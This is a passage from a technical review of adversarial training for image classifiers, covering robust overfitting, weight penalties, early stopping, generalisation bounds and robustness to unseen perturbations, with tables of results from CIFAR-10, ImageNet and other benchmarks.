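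MNIST resembles this favourable case, because most pixels are clearly ink or clearly background and a moderate change in brightness seldom matters. Goodfellow and colleagues reported in 2014 that adding FGSM training to a maxout network that already used dropout reduced clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten test images. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with 1.14% error, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. The gain was larger in the network that needed more regularisation. Ordinary methods could do about as well, since a pretrained network with dropout had already reached 0.79%.

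Larger image-recognition systems have used adversarial examples purely to improve clean accuracy. AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a network on both clean and attacked images but uses separate batch-normalisation layers for each, because their statistics inside the network differ. At test time, the network uses only the normalisation layers for clean images. Xie and colleagues reported that networks trained this way were more accurate on ImageNet than the same networks with ordinary training. This suggests that a network can learn something useful about clean images from attacked ones, and that some of the usual loss in clean accuracy comes from using the same normalisation layers for both.

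The choice of perturbation set can matter more than whether training uses the worst perturbation in it. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of about a tenth of the image, which are natural variations in photographs. For each image, their adversarial version tried ten such changes and trained on the one with the highest loss. A second version picked one at random, which is ordinary data augmentation.

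| Training on rotations and shifts | Clean error | Error under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Random choice | 4.9% | 32.3% |
| Worst of ten | 5.0% | 26.1% |

Random augmentation and searching for the worst case both slightly lowered clean error. The search made the network more robust, with almost no increase in clean error over random augmentation, but random augmentation provided most of the robustness without a search.

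### Tuning for clean error or for a threat

Developers normally choose the strength of weight decay, dropout or augmentation by measuring error on held-out clean data. If no amount of weight decay helps, they can set $\lambda$ to zero, so well-tuned weight decay should rarely raise clean error by more than the measurement noise. In an overfitted network, such as Tanay and Griffin's LeNet, weight decay can lower clean error.

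Choosing the radius by the same procedure would usually set it to zero, which means no adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, the best radius for clean accuracy was zero, and on MNIST it was 0.1, a third of the radius the model was meant to withstand. A developer who wants robustness has to set the radius from the expected perturbations instead, and accept the resulting clean error. The threes-and-sevens experiment showed that weight decay loses its advantage on clean error if developers likewise set its strength for robustness.

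## Does regularisation close the gap between robust training error and robust test error?

Regularisation can close the gap, but penalties strong enough to do so leave robust test error higher than early stopping does. The evidence comes mainly from the 2020 paper that introduced the term "robust overfitting".

### Robust error rises late in training

In ordinary training, a deep network's test error usually keeps falling or levels off after the network has fitted all its training data, so developers tend to train for as long as they can. Rice and colleagues found that training this long is harmful in adversarial training. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and divided the learning rate by ten after passes 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction in learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while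 robust error on the training images kept falling.

The same thing happened on every dataset tested. These are the results for L-infinity attacks, with a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other datasets. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end | Clean error at the lowest point | Clean error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
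| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In the first three rows, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points. A developer who uses clean accuracy to decide when to stop training, as Durgule did, would not see this rise and might keep the overfitted weights.

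The ImageNet row is weaker evidence than the others. Rice and colleagues continued training a released model with 66.4% robust error instead of training a network from scratch. Its error fluctuated so much that the final average has a standard deviation of almost nine points, which makes the size of the change uncertain, though its direction is clear.

Robust overfitting also affects comparisons between methods. The 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10 that TRADES was known for, which people took for a large improvement on PGD training, came from an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack, so the apparent improvement came mostly from stopping training early.

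Developers shouldn't use test error to choose a checkpoint, but a small held-out set works almost as well. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images held out to decide when to stop training, a ResNet-18 had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at its best checkpoint. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse.

### Weight penalties and augmentation against early stopping

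Rice and colleagues then added the usual remedies for overfitting to PGD training of a ResNet-18, tuning the strength of each. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last method adds 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier.

| Added to PGD training on CIFAR-10 | Robust error at the end | Robust error, best checkpoint | Clean error, best checkpoint |
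|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% | 18.2% |
| L1 penalty | 53.0% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| L2 penalty | 55.2% or 51.4% | 46.4% | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 48.8% | 46.7% | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 49.1% | 46.3% | 19.0% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1% | 40.2% | 17.2% |

No method did better at the end of training than early stopping alone. Weak penalties did not prevent robust overfitting. The strongest L1 and L2 penalties eliminated it, so robust training error and robust test error matched, but both were high.

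Early stopping and regularisation work better together than Rice and colleagues suggest. They conclude that adding a penalty to early stopping brings no significant improvement, which is true of robust error. But the best checkpoint with an L2 penalty had a clean error of 14.9%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping alone, at nearly the same robust error. This 3.3-point difference matters for a system that mostly receives clean inputs, though the comparison rests on single training runs and needs repeating.

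The paper gives two values for the final error under the L2 penalty, and the one in the main text and its table is 55.2%. This is not directly comparable with the 51.4% for the network with no added penalty, because that network is a Wide ResNet and the penalised one is a ResNet-18. Rice and colleagues say that a Wide ResNet typically has about 3.5 points less error than a ResNet-18, so a ResNet-18 with no added penalty would probably have ended near 55%, and the penalty would have made almost no difference.

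The appendix also gives 51.4% for the L2-penalised ResNet-18, which would mean the penalty lowered the error by about 3.5 points. The rest of the paper doesn't make clear which figure is correct. The appendix lists a rise of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint, which is consistent with 55.2%. But the text calls L2 the best explicit penalty, which can be true only if the figure is 51.4%, because the L1 penalty ended at 53.0%. With either figure, L2 finished at least 4.5 points behind early stopping.

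The best penalty strength is also uncertain, because the text gives 0.05, a figure caption gives 0.005, and the search included both. The smaller value is more plausible, since *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) found that 0.00089 was the best setting for a Wide ResNet. The basic training recipe already included weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiment compares strong decay with ordinary decay and doesn't show what happens without any.

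Using a smaller network does not solve the problem either. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet lowered robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and from 51.4% to 48.8% at the end of training, although robust overfitting remained.

### Robust learning can need more examples

The gap is larger partly because a training set big enough for clean accuracy may be too small for robustness. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proves this for a simple model of the data, in which each of $d$ features equals the label, +1 or −1, plus independent Gaussian noise.

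Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The simplest learning rule multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average as the weight vector. With one training example, each weight is 1 plus noise. On a new input, the errors in the weights largely cancel, and the average margin is about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, so clean error is about 0.004%.

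An adversary who moves every feature by 0.25 reduces the margin by 0.25 times the L1 norm of the weights, where errors in the weights add up instead of cancelling. The average size of a weight is about 4.1, so the attack removes slightly more than the average margin, and robust error is about one half. With four training examples, the weights are accurate enough to bring robust error well below 1%.

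Four examples is very few, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as $\sqrt d$ if the noise increases with the dimension $d$ so that one example remains just enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and co-authors show that no learning algorithm can do much better. Their proof assumes Gaussian classes and L-infinity attacks, so it doesn't establish how many photographs a deep network needs. But it shows that a large robust gap need not come from a bad training method, and that more data may be the only complete remedy.

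### Complexity bounds and their limits

Another way to explain the gap is to measure how easily a class of models can fit noise. Rademacher complexity does this by assigning a random sign $\xi_i$ to each of $n$ training inputs and asking how well the best model in the class can match the signs:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\xi\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

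The smaller this is, the smaller the possible difference between training and test loss. For linear classifiers whose weights have an L2 norm of at most $W$, it is at most $W\max_i\|x_i\|_2/\sqrt n$. An L-infinity attack also subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from every margin. Since the L1 norm of the weights can be as large as $W\sqrt d$, this adds a term of up to

$$\frac{\epsilon W\sqrt d}{\sqrt n}.$$

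Yin et al. (2019) derived this kind of dependence on dimension. If we limit the L1 norm to $W$ instead, the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears from the added term.

The extra term is small for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius. With 3,072 values per image, $\epsilon\sqrt d$ is 1.74, while an image whose values average 0.5 has an L2 length of at least 27.7. The attack therefore adds about 6% or less to the ordinary bound. The formula explains why the choice of norm matters for linear models in high dimensions, but it doesn't explain why a deep network's robust gap is so much larger than its clean gap.

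For a much richer class of models, the attack may add no dependence on dimension. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers all functions with outputs between −1 and 1 that change by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs. For the squared loss and L2 attacks, it proves that the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss is at most twice that of the clean loss, whatever the attack radius. This is because the worst squared loss near an input occurs at either the highest or the lowest value the function takes there. As functions of the input, both extremes change no faster than the original function, so the robust loss depends on only two functions from the same class.

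When More and colleagues consider only functions with a small loss, the ones training tends to find, their bound does depend on the radius. But their results are of little use for estimating how many images a network needs. They conclude that a function that fits noisy training data closely must have an $L$ of order at least $n^{1/d}$. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and doubling the number of images barely changes it.

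### Longer training and larger radii

Neither kind of bound explains why robust error should rise during training. Stability bounds are more relevant because they are derived from the individual steps of the training algorithm. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example changes the final weights only slightly, so it can't have memorised much about that example.

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, analyse adversarial training divided among several computers that exchange their weights (the "diffusion" of the title). For $n$ examples in total, $T$ updates and a constant learning rate $\mu$, they bound the expected robust generalisation gap by

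$$2L_w\,\mu T\Big(L_{wx}\,\epsilon+\frac{L_w}{n}\Big).$$

$L_w$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $L_{wx}$ limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. The bound grows with the perturbation radius and the length of training. The radius matters because a slight change in the weights can make a very different perturbation the worst one, which abruptly changes the next update.

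Training for longer also reduces the optimisation error, by an amount that Hosseini and colleagues put at the order of $1/(\mu T)$. If we ignore constants and the effect of the learning rate's own noise, the total is smallest when

$$\mu T\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\epsilon+1/n}}.$$

With plenty of data, a radius four times as large calls for about half as much training, which is a theoretical argument for early stopping. In experiments with logistic regression on 100 artificial examples, the robust gap grew with both the radius and the number of updates, consistent with the bound.

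The proof assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, but some of the pattern still appears in them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) reports mild robust overfitting in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, and more severe overfitting at larger radii up to 8/255.

But the bound gets the timing wrong, so it can't be used to calculate when to stop training. It grows with the sum of the learning rates over all updates, and in the schedule of Rice and colleagues about 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 passes. Robust test error rose mainly afterwards, once the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its starting value. The term containing $\epsilon$ also doesn't shrink as data accumulate, although for a simple model the true gap does. The bound is still a reason to expect a large gap at large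 radii.

### Why a penalty can help even without noise

Weight decay can lower robust error even when the training outcomes contain no noise, although the usual argument for it is that it stops a model from fitting noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows this for linear regression with more variables than examples, under perturbations that leave the true outcome unchanged.

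The fitted model can put too little weight on the true direction, and it can put weight on irrelevant directions. The two mistakes count equally towards clean error, but weight on irrelevant directions counts more towards robust error because an attacker can exploit it. As the ridge penalty grows from zero, this second mistake shrinks faster than the first grows, so a positive penalty gives the lowest robust error.

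We used their formula to calculate a case with twice as many variables as examples, no noise and an L2 radius of 0.4. The minimum-norm exact fit has an expected squared error of 0.500 on clean inputs and 0.766 under attack. A penalty of 0.2 raises the clean error to 0.517 and lowers the robust error to 0.746. Tuning the penalty on clean data would set it to zero and miss this small improvement in robust error.

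Donhauser and colleagues also trained with attacks, using logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 8,000 features. An L2 penalty and early stopping each lowered both clean and robust error. In linear regression the two methods are closely related, because gradient descent that starts from zero weights and stops early ends near a solution that an L2 penalty would give. But Rice and colleagues found early stopping clearly better than an L2 penalty in a deep network, so this close relationship does not carry over.

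### When adversarial training raises robust error

With very few training examples, adversarial training can overfit so much that its robust error is higher than ordinary training's, even against the attack used in training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for what they call directed attacks, which remove information about the correct class. Examples are a sticker on a traffic sign or motion blur on a flying bird.

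In their model, the first feature is $r/2$ for one class and $-r/2$ for the other, and the remaining features are noise. The attacker may change only the first feature, by less than $r/2$, so it always keeps its sign and a classifier that uses it alone makes no errors. With fewer examples than features, however, the noise can also separate the training set. The classifier with the largest margin combines both sources in the ratio

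$$\text{weight on the signal} : \text{weight on the noise} \;=\; (r-2\epsilon) : 2\tilde\gamma,$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the margin that the noise features alone would provide. Training at a larger radius makes the signal look weaker, so the classifier relies more on noise that happened to match the labels. The noise won't match the labels of new inputs.

Ordinary training gives a robust error of about 2%, and adversarial training about 30%, when $r=12$, the radius is 4.5, and there are 50 examples with 1,000 features whose noise has standard deviation 1. Clarysse and colleagues prove that robust error rises steadily with the training radius throughout this setting.

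In the published version of the paper, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) test the idea on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, using networks already trained on ImageNet. Under a motion-blur attack, adversarial training raised robust error with 20 training images and lowered it with 50. The adversarially trained networks changed their answers under attack slightly less often but made many more errors on clean images. Adversarial training had a similar effect under an attack that brightened or darkened the bird.

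Standard regularisation did not solve the problem. It persisted even though Clarysse and colleagues chose the weight decay and learning rate for each experiment to minimise robust error on held-out images, and early stopping did not remove it either. Adversarial training did help against ordinary L-infinity and L2 attacks, though, even with few images. A team with a few dozen examples of a rare condition should therefore compare adversarial training with standard training, especially if the perturbation hides the object.

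### Matching the penalty to the attack

If we combine adversarial training with a weight penalty, we have to choose a norm for the penalty. For a linear model, the natural choice is the dual of the attack norm. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, test this choice by calculating the exact errors of linear classifiers in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. They conclude that the dual norm can significantly improve both robustness and accuracy, and that when data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the attack radius increases.

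An L1 penalty suits L-infinity attacks. Without an explicit penalty, gradient descent tends to give a linear model weights with a small L2 norm, which is the wrong norm for these attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues note that other training algorithms lead to other norms, so a developer can influence the norm by choosing the algorithm as well as the penalty.

Experiments on deep networks have not confirmed the recommendation. Rice and colleagues used L-infinity attacks and found that the best checkpoint had 48.6% robust error with an L1 penalty and 46.4% with L2. The theory assumes a linear classifier and Gaussian inputs with uncorrelated features. In a deep network, the first-order increase in loss from an L-infinity attack depends on the L1 norm of the input gradient, which is only loosely related to the L1 norm of the weights in each layer, so the norm of the penalty is one more setting to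 test.

### Letting the decay follow the gradient

Adversarial training is sensitive to the strength of weight decay as well as its norm. Ghiasi and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with many fixed strengths. Small values led to robust overfitting, and large ones kept the networks from fitting the attacked training images. Even at the best value, 0.00089, the loss on attacked held-out images rose late in training.

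Their explanation is that a fixed strength can't suit every stage of training. Each update moves the weights $w$ by the gradient of the loss, $\nabla_w L$, and by a pull towards zero of size $\lambda\|w\|$. As the gradient changes, so does the balance between the two. Adaptive weight decay keeps the balance constant by recomputing the strength at each update:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\text{awd}}\;\frac{\|\nabla_w L\|}{\|w_t\|}$$

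With $\lambda_{\text{awd}}=0.022$, the value chosen for CIFAR-10, the pull towards zero is always about 2.2% as strong as the pull from the loss. The extra computation is negligible. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with early stopping for both methods and the best setting found for each. Flowers is a dataset of flower photographs, and Tiny ImageNet contains small images in 200 classes.

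| Data | Best fixed decay | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, adaptive | Clean accuracy, fixed | Clean accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.19% | 50.03% | 84.31% | 87.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.53% | 27.15% | 60.15% | 61.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.73% | 19.74% | 47.87% | 48.46% |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 44.16% | 47.10% | 92.04% | 93.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.00089 | 78.73% | 79.24% | 83.96% | 85.42% |
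| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.35% | 39.22% | 90.98% | 90.39% |

Robust accuracy rose on all six datasets, by between 0.5 and 6.9 points, and clean accuracy rose on five. The best fixed decay varied by a factor of 10,000 between datasets, while the best adaptive setting varied by a factor of less than five, so a developer with a new dataset would find tuning the adaptive setting much easier.

However, the CIFAR-10 baseline looks weak. Its 45.19% is below the 46.74% that Wang and colleagues report for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 under the same attack, even though the baseline is a Wide ResNet, which should do better. Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually, and Rice and colleagues had found that gradual schedules gave worse best checkpoints than a sudden cut. Part of the improvement may therefore only offset the effect of the gradual schedule, and the gain would likely be smaller with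 a well-tuned training recipe.

It is also unclear whether the adaptive method works by making the network simpler. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the weight norm from 35.58 to 7.11. By van Laarhoven's formula, weights five times smaller make the effective learning rate about 25 times higher in the layers with batch normalisation. The benefit might come from this higher rate as much as from any limit on complexity. Comparing the two methods at equal effective learning rates would help settle the question.

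### Weight perturbation and soft labels

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Dongxian Wu and co-authors introduced in 2020, applies the idea of a worst case to the network's own weights. Before each update, it looks for a small change $v$ to the weights that increases the loss on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{v\in V}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta+v,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

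The set $V$ limits the change in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Training then favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. A network that has memorised its training images often loses that fit under such changes, so the method discourages memorisation. Weight decay, by contrast, penalises large weights even if the loss around them is flat. Wei and colleagues list flatness regularisation among the established remedies for robust overfitting.

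In their own work on labels, they suggest that robust overfitting occurs partly because the network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from the eight other CIFAR-10 classes. But the usual training label for a car image gives 100% to "car" and nothing to "truck", so wheels also raise the score of a wrong class. Early in training, shared features help more than they hurt. Once the robust training loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by relying on features specific to one class, which are less reliable on new images.

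To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the same internal features for each pair of classes when it classified attacked images. The overlap increased until pass 108 of 200, where robust test accuracy was highest, then fell substantially by the end of training. The pattern held across several datasets, architectures and norms. This is still a correlation, and memorising individual images could reduce the overlap without the loss of shared features causing the drop in robust test accuracy.

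The hypothesis does explain why soft labels help. In knowledge distillation, a second network supplies the training targets. It might label an image 85% "car" and 10% "truck", so the network being trained is penalised less for using the wheels, which both classes share. Wei and colleagues cite a result in which this method raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%. In their own distillation run, the overlap hardly changed between the best checkpoint and the last.

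### More images, real or generated

Extra data gave the largest improvement in the comparison by Rice and colleagues. Together with early stopping, the 500,000 unlabelled photographs lowered robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. Each pass took twice as much computation, and robust test error swung by almost ten points between passes even after training had converged. Picking the best of many fluctuating checkpoints by test error makes a method look somewhat better than it is, so the true advantage is probably a little below 6.5 points.

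The strongest recipes now use generated images instead of collected ones. Generated images address the shortage that Schmidt and co-authors identified, and with millions of them a network has less opportunity to memorise each one. They can have a larger effect than any penalty in this section. They raised robust accuracy by 16.9 points in Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, though a convolutional network would probably gain less. The images must also resemble those the system will receive in deployment, which is harder to ensure for a rare disease than for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

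Recent work still uses several of the older remedies. Durgule's 2026 recipe relies on early stopping, and Wei and colleagues' 2025 experiments show that a standard ResNet-18 still overfits without it. Wang and colleagues' 2026 method also includes a penalty, but its gain of 1.2 points under AutoAttack is far smaller than the gain from generated data in the transformer. When the dataset is fixed and no good image generator is available, early stopping on held-out robust error should come first, then tuning weight decay for robustness, and only then soft labels or weight perturbation.

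## Which approach holds up better against perturbations not seen in training?

Early stopping and extra data lower robust error on the perturbations used in training, but a deployed model also receives inputs altered in other ways. A perturbation may exceed the training radius or be bounded in a different norm. Natural corruption, such as blur or fog, is not chosen by an adversary and usually isn't captured by a norm bound. The data can also change, for example when a background that appeared with one class in training no longer does.

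Adversarial training does far better than ordinary training against perturbations with larger radii or other norms than those used in training. On natural corruptions, augmentation or a much milder form of adversarial training has given higher accuracy. No method helps consistently when the data themselves change.

### Accuracy and the drop in accuracy

In the largest comparison, *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 robust models, most of them trained for robustness, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One group of tests replaced the original images with corrupted versions, using 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, or with images from four other datasets with the same classes. Another group applied six attacks, most of them unlike those used in training, to the original images. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models.

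| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on changed images | Drop | Accuracy under L-infinity attack, 8/255 | Average accuracy under the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 18.8 | 49.4% | 27.9% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 71.6% | 57.1% | 14.5 | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 14.4 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 13.0 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

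Perceptual adversarial training limits how much a perturbation can change a network's internal activations, a measure meant to approximate how different two images look to a person. PLAT, from a 2022 paper by Kireev and co-authors on common corruptions, is a mild form of adversarial training, far too weak to stop the usual attack. CARD-Deck, a set of compressed networks, led RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions when Li and colleagues tested it.

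Models can rank differently by accuracy on perturbed images than by the drop from clean accuracy. Perceptual training has a smaller drop than PGD training but mislabels more of the perturbed images. Its drop is almost the same as PLAT's, although PLAT is 23 points more accurate on those images. Accuracy on perturbed images matters more for deployment, because a model can have a small drop simply because its clean accuracy is low.

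The same problem affects a warning from Li and colleagues that the most robust models lose the most robustness when conditions change. Their top-ranked model fell 30.6 points, from 70.7% robust accuracy in the usual test to an average of 40.1% in the new tests. One of the weakest fell 18.3 points, from 43.3% to 25.0%. But each kept about 57% of its robust accuracy, and the top-ranked model still scored 15 points higher in the new tests.

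### A larger radius

Adversarial training at one radius also gives considerable protection at larger ones. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested ResNet-50s that classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using L-infinity attacks at six radii, doubling from 1/255 to 32/255. Average accuracy across the six radii was about 4% with ordinary training and 28% with adversarial training at 1/255, although five of the six test radii were larger than that. With adversarial training at 4/255, it was about 44%.

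These figures look better than the usual robust accuracies partly because each attack had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

Li and colleagues found the same for CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 and attacked at 12/255. Accuracy at the smaller radius predicted accuracy at the larger one well. The PGD-trained network in the table averaged 45.5% over the 12/255 attack and an L2 attack of radius 0.5, while PLAT and CARD-Deck scored 0.0%.

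A team that expects somewhat stronger attacks than it trained on can therefore still select models by robust error at the training radius. This does not extend to very large radii, because every model fails there. The small weight-decayed network from 2018 outperformed a large one only at radii where both misclassified most images.

### Another norm

Making a model more robust to perturbations in one norm can make it less robust to those in another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting.

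The problem Tsipras and colleagues built shows how this can happen. Its L-infinity adversary can reverse the average of the 10,000 weak features but not the strong feature. An L1 adversary allowed to change the features by a total of 2 can turn the strong feature from 1 to −1, but if it spreads that change over the weak features, it moves their average by only 0.0002, compared with a mean of 0.04.

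After either attack, the strong feature and the weak average usually indicate different labels, and the input doesn't show which one the adversary changed. If the adversary may choose between the two attacks, no classifier can correctly label much more than half of the inputs.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained MNIST networks on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together, but these networks reached only 50% robust accuracy. They attribute part of the failure to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful for finding attacks even though the network is still vulnerable. Training then uses weak perturbations, which do little to improve robustness. The 50% figure therefore doesn't isolate the accuracy lost to the trade-off between robustness to different attacks.

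Robustness carried over between norms much better on the ImageNet photographs. Kang and colleagues score each network's accuracy under an attack, over six attack sizes, relative to the best accuracy that adversarial training on that attack achieved. A score of 100 means the network did as well as networks trained for that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks had trained on.

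| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | L2 score | Mean score, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
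| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training with L-infinity attacks at 4/255 raised the L2 score from 17.2 to 73.6. Beyond 8/255, the network increasingly specialised in resisting L-infinity attacks. At 32/255 the L-infinity score was higher, but the L2 score had fallen by more than 30 points and the mean score by more than 10. A developer who measured only the L-infinity score would have missed these drops and chosen too large a radius.

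L2 training held up better against unseen perturbations than L-infinity training. At a radius of 4.7, it had higher clean accuracy and a higher mean score than L-infinity training at 8/255. Larger training perturbations can't explain this, because an L-infinity perturbation that moves every value in one of these images by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 12.2.

OODRobustBench seems to show the opposite, but the gap it reports reflects the choice of test attacks at least as much as the training norm. On average, CIFAR-10 models trained with L-infinity attacks lost 18 points of robust accuracy on the new attacks, while those trained with L2 attacks lost 42. The L2 models faced harder tests because they came from a benchmark with a radius of 0.5 but were tested on an L2 attack of radius 1 and an L-infinity attack whose perturbations can reach an L2 length of 1.74. The L-infinity models faced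 an L2 attack of radius 0.5, which is short compared with the perturbations they were trained on.

Training on several norms at once has brought little benefit. Kang and colleagues combined L-infinity and L2 attacks, which took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Combining L-infinity and L1 attacks was worse than L1 training alone. In one pair of runs, it lowered the L1 score from 81 to 72 and the L-infinity score from 54 to 51. A trade-off between the two norms would not lower both scores, so the combined problem was probably harder to optimise.

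### Attacks outside the usual norms

The six other attacks in the ImageNet comparison are an L1 attack and five that are not defined by a pixel norm. One of the five warps the image, and another alters the coefficients that JPEG compression stores. The other three add fog, snow or a striped texture, optimised to harm the classifier's accuracy as much as possible. Random versions of the newly designed attacks reduced the same classifiers' accuracy only slightly, so we cannot infer from results on adversarial fog how well a model performs in real fog.

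Augmentation gave some protection against these attacks. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations. It raised the mean score of a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet from 13.2 to 23.2, and its clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. Adversarial training at 1/255 raised the mean score more, from 14.0 to 30.7, but lowered clean accuracy by half a point. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the adversarially trained networks learned from 100 classes instead of 1,000.

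The average also hides large differences between attacks. AugMix left the score against the JPEG attack unchanged at 1.8. It raised the score against fog from 15.8 to 28.6, and fog was the only attack against which L2 adversarial training brought no substantial improvement.

A fog score of 28.6 still corresponds to an average accuracy of only about 21%. The best networks trained on adversarial fog kept at least 64.7% accuracy at every strength tested, so a network can learn to handle this fog, but training on L2 perturbations didn't produce that ability.

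Robust error under the perturbations used in training poorly predicts error under some unseen attacks. Li and colleagues found that L-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10 predicted robustness to an attack that changes colours, but had almost no relationship with robustness to an attack that shifts pixels slightly or to one of two perceptual attacks. A team concerned about attacks like the last two has to test for them directly.

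Perceptual adversarial training was designed to defend against unseen attacks. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, it averaged 48.4% accuracy on the four attacks outside the usual norms, compared with 19.1% for PGD training. But two of those four attacks limit perturbations by perceptual distance, as the training did, so they were not truly unseen. Perceptual training was also 21 points less accurate than PGD training under the usual L-infinity attack.

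Adding variation regularisation to adversarial training can improve robustness to unseen attacks. The regulariser penalises differences in a network's internal features between perturbed copies of the same image. For a ResNet-18, it raised average accuracy under the six attacks from 27.9% to 31.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by much more, from 83.4% to 72.9%.

A few other methods did much better than their ordinary robust accuracy would predict. One, hypersphere embedding, fixes the length of the final features and of the weights applied to them. It scored 46.2% on the six attacks, while a TRADES network with nearly the same robust accuracy on the trained set scored 26.5%. This moved the method from 70th place to third in the overall ranking. Rescaling a network's outputs can weaken the gradients that attacks use, so the result needs checking with attacks designed for this method.

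### Noise, blur and fog

Adversarial training helps against random noise because it increases the distance between images and the decision boundary. An adversary moves an image straight towards the boundary, while random noise spreads over thousands of directions, so only a small part of it points that way. Suppose the boundary is flat and the noise changes each pixel value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. An image at distance 0.1 from the boundary crosses it 16% of the time. At distance 0.5, it crosses less than once in a million times, even though the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 5.5. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) confirms that increasing this distance provably increases robustness to random noise.

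Fog and loss of contrast work differently, because they weaken the content of the image. If an object is 60 brightness levels lighter than its background and contrast falls to a tenth, the difference shrinks to 6 levels. A network trained at 8/255 is trained not to respond to changes of up to 8 levels, so it may not respond to the object's outline either. An attack also does more damage to a low-contrast image, because at half contrast a perturbation of 8 levels is as large relative to the content as one of 16 levels on the original.

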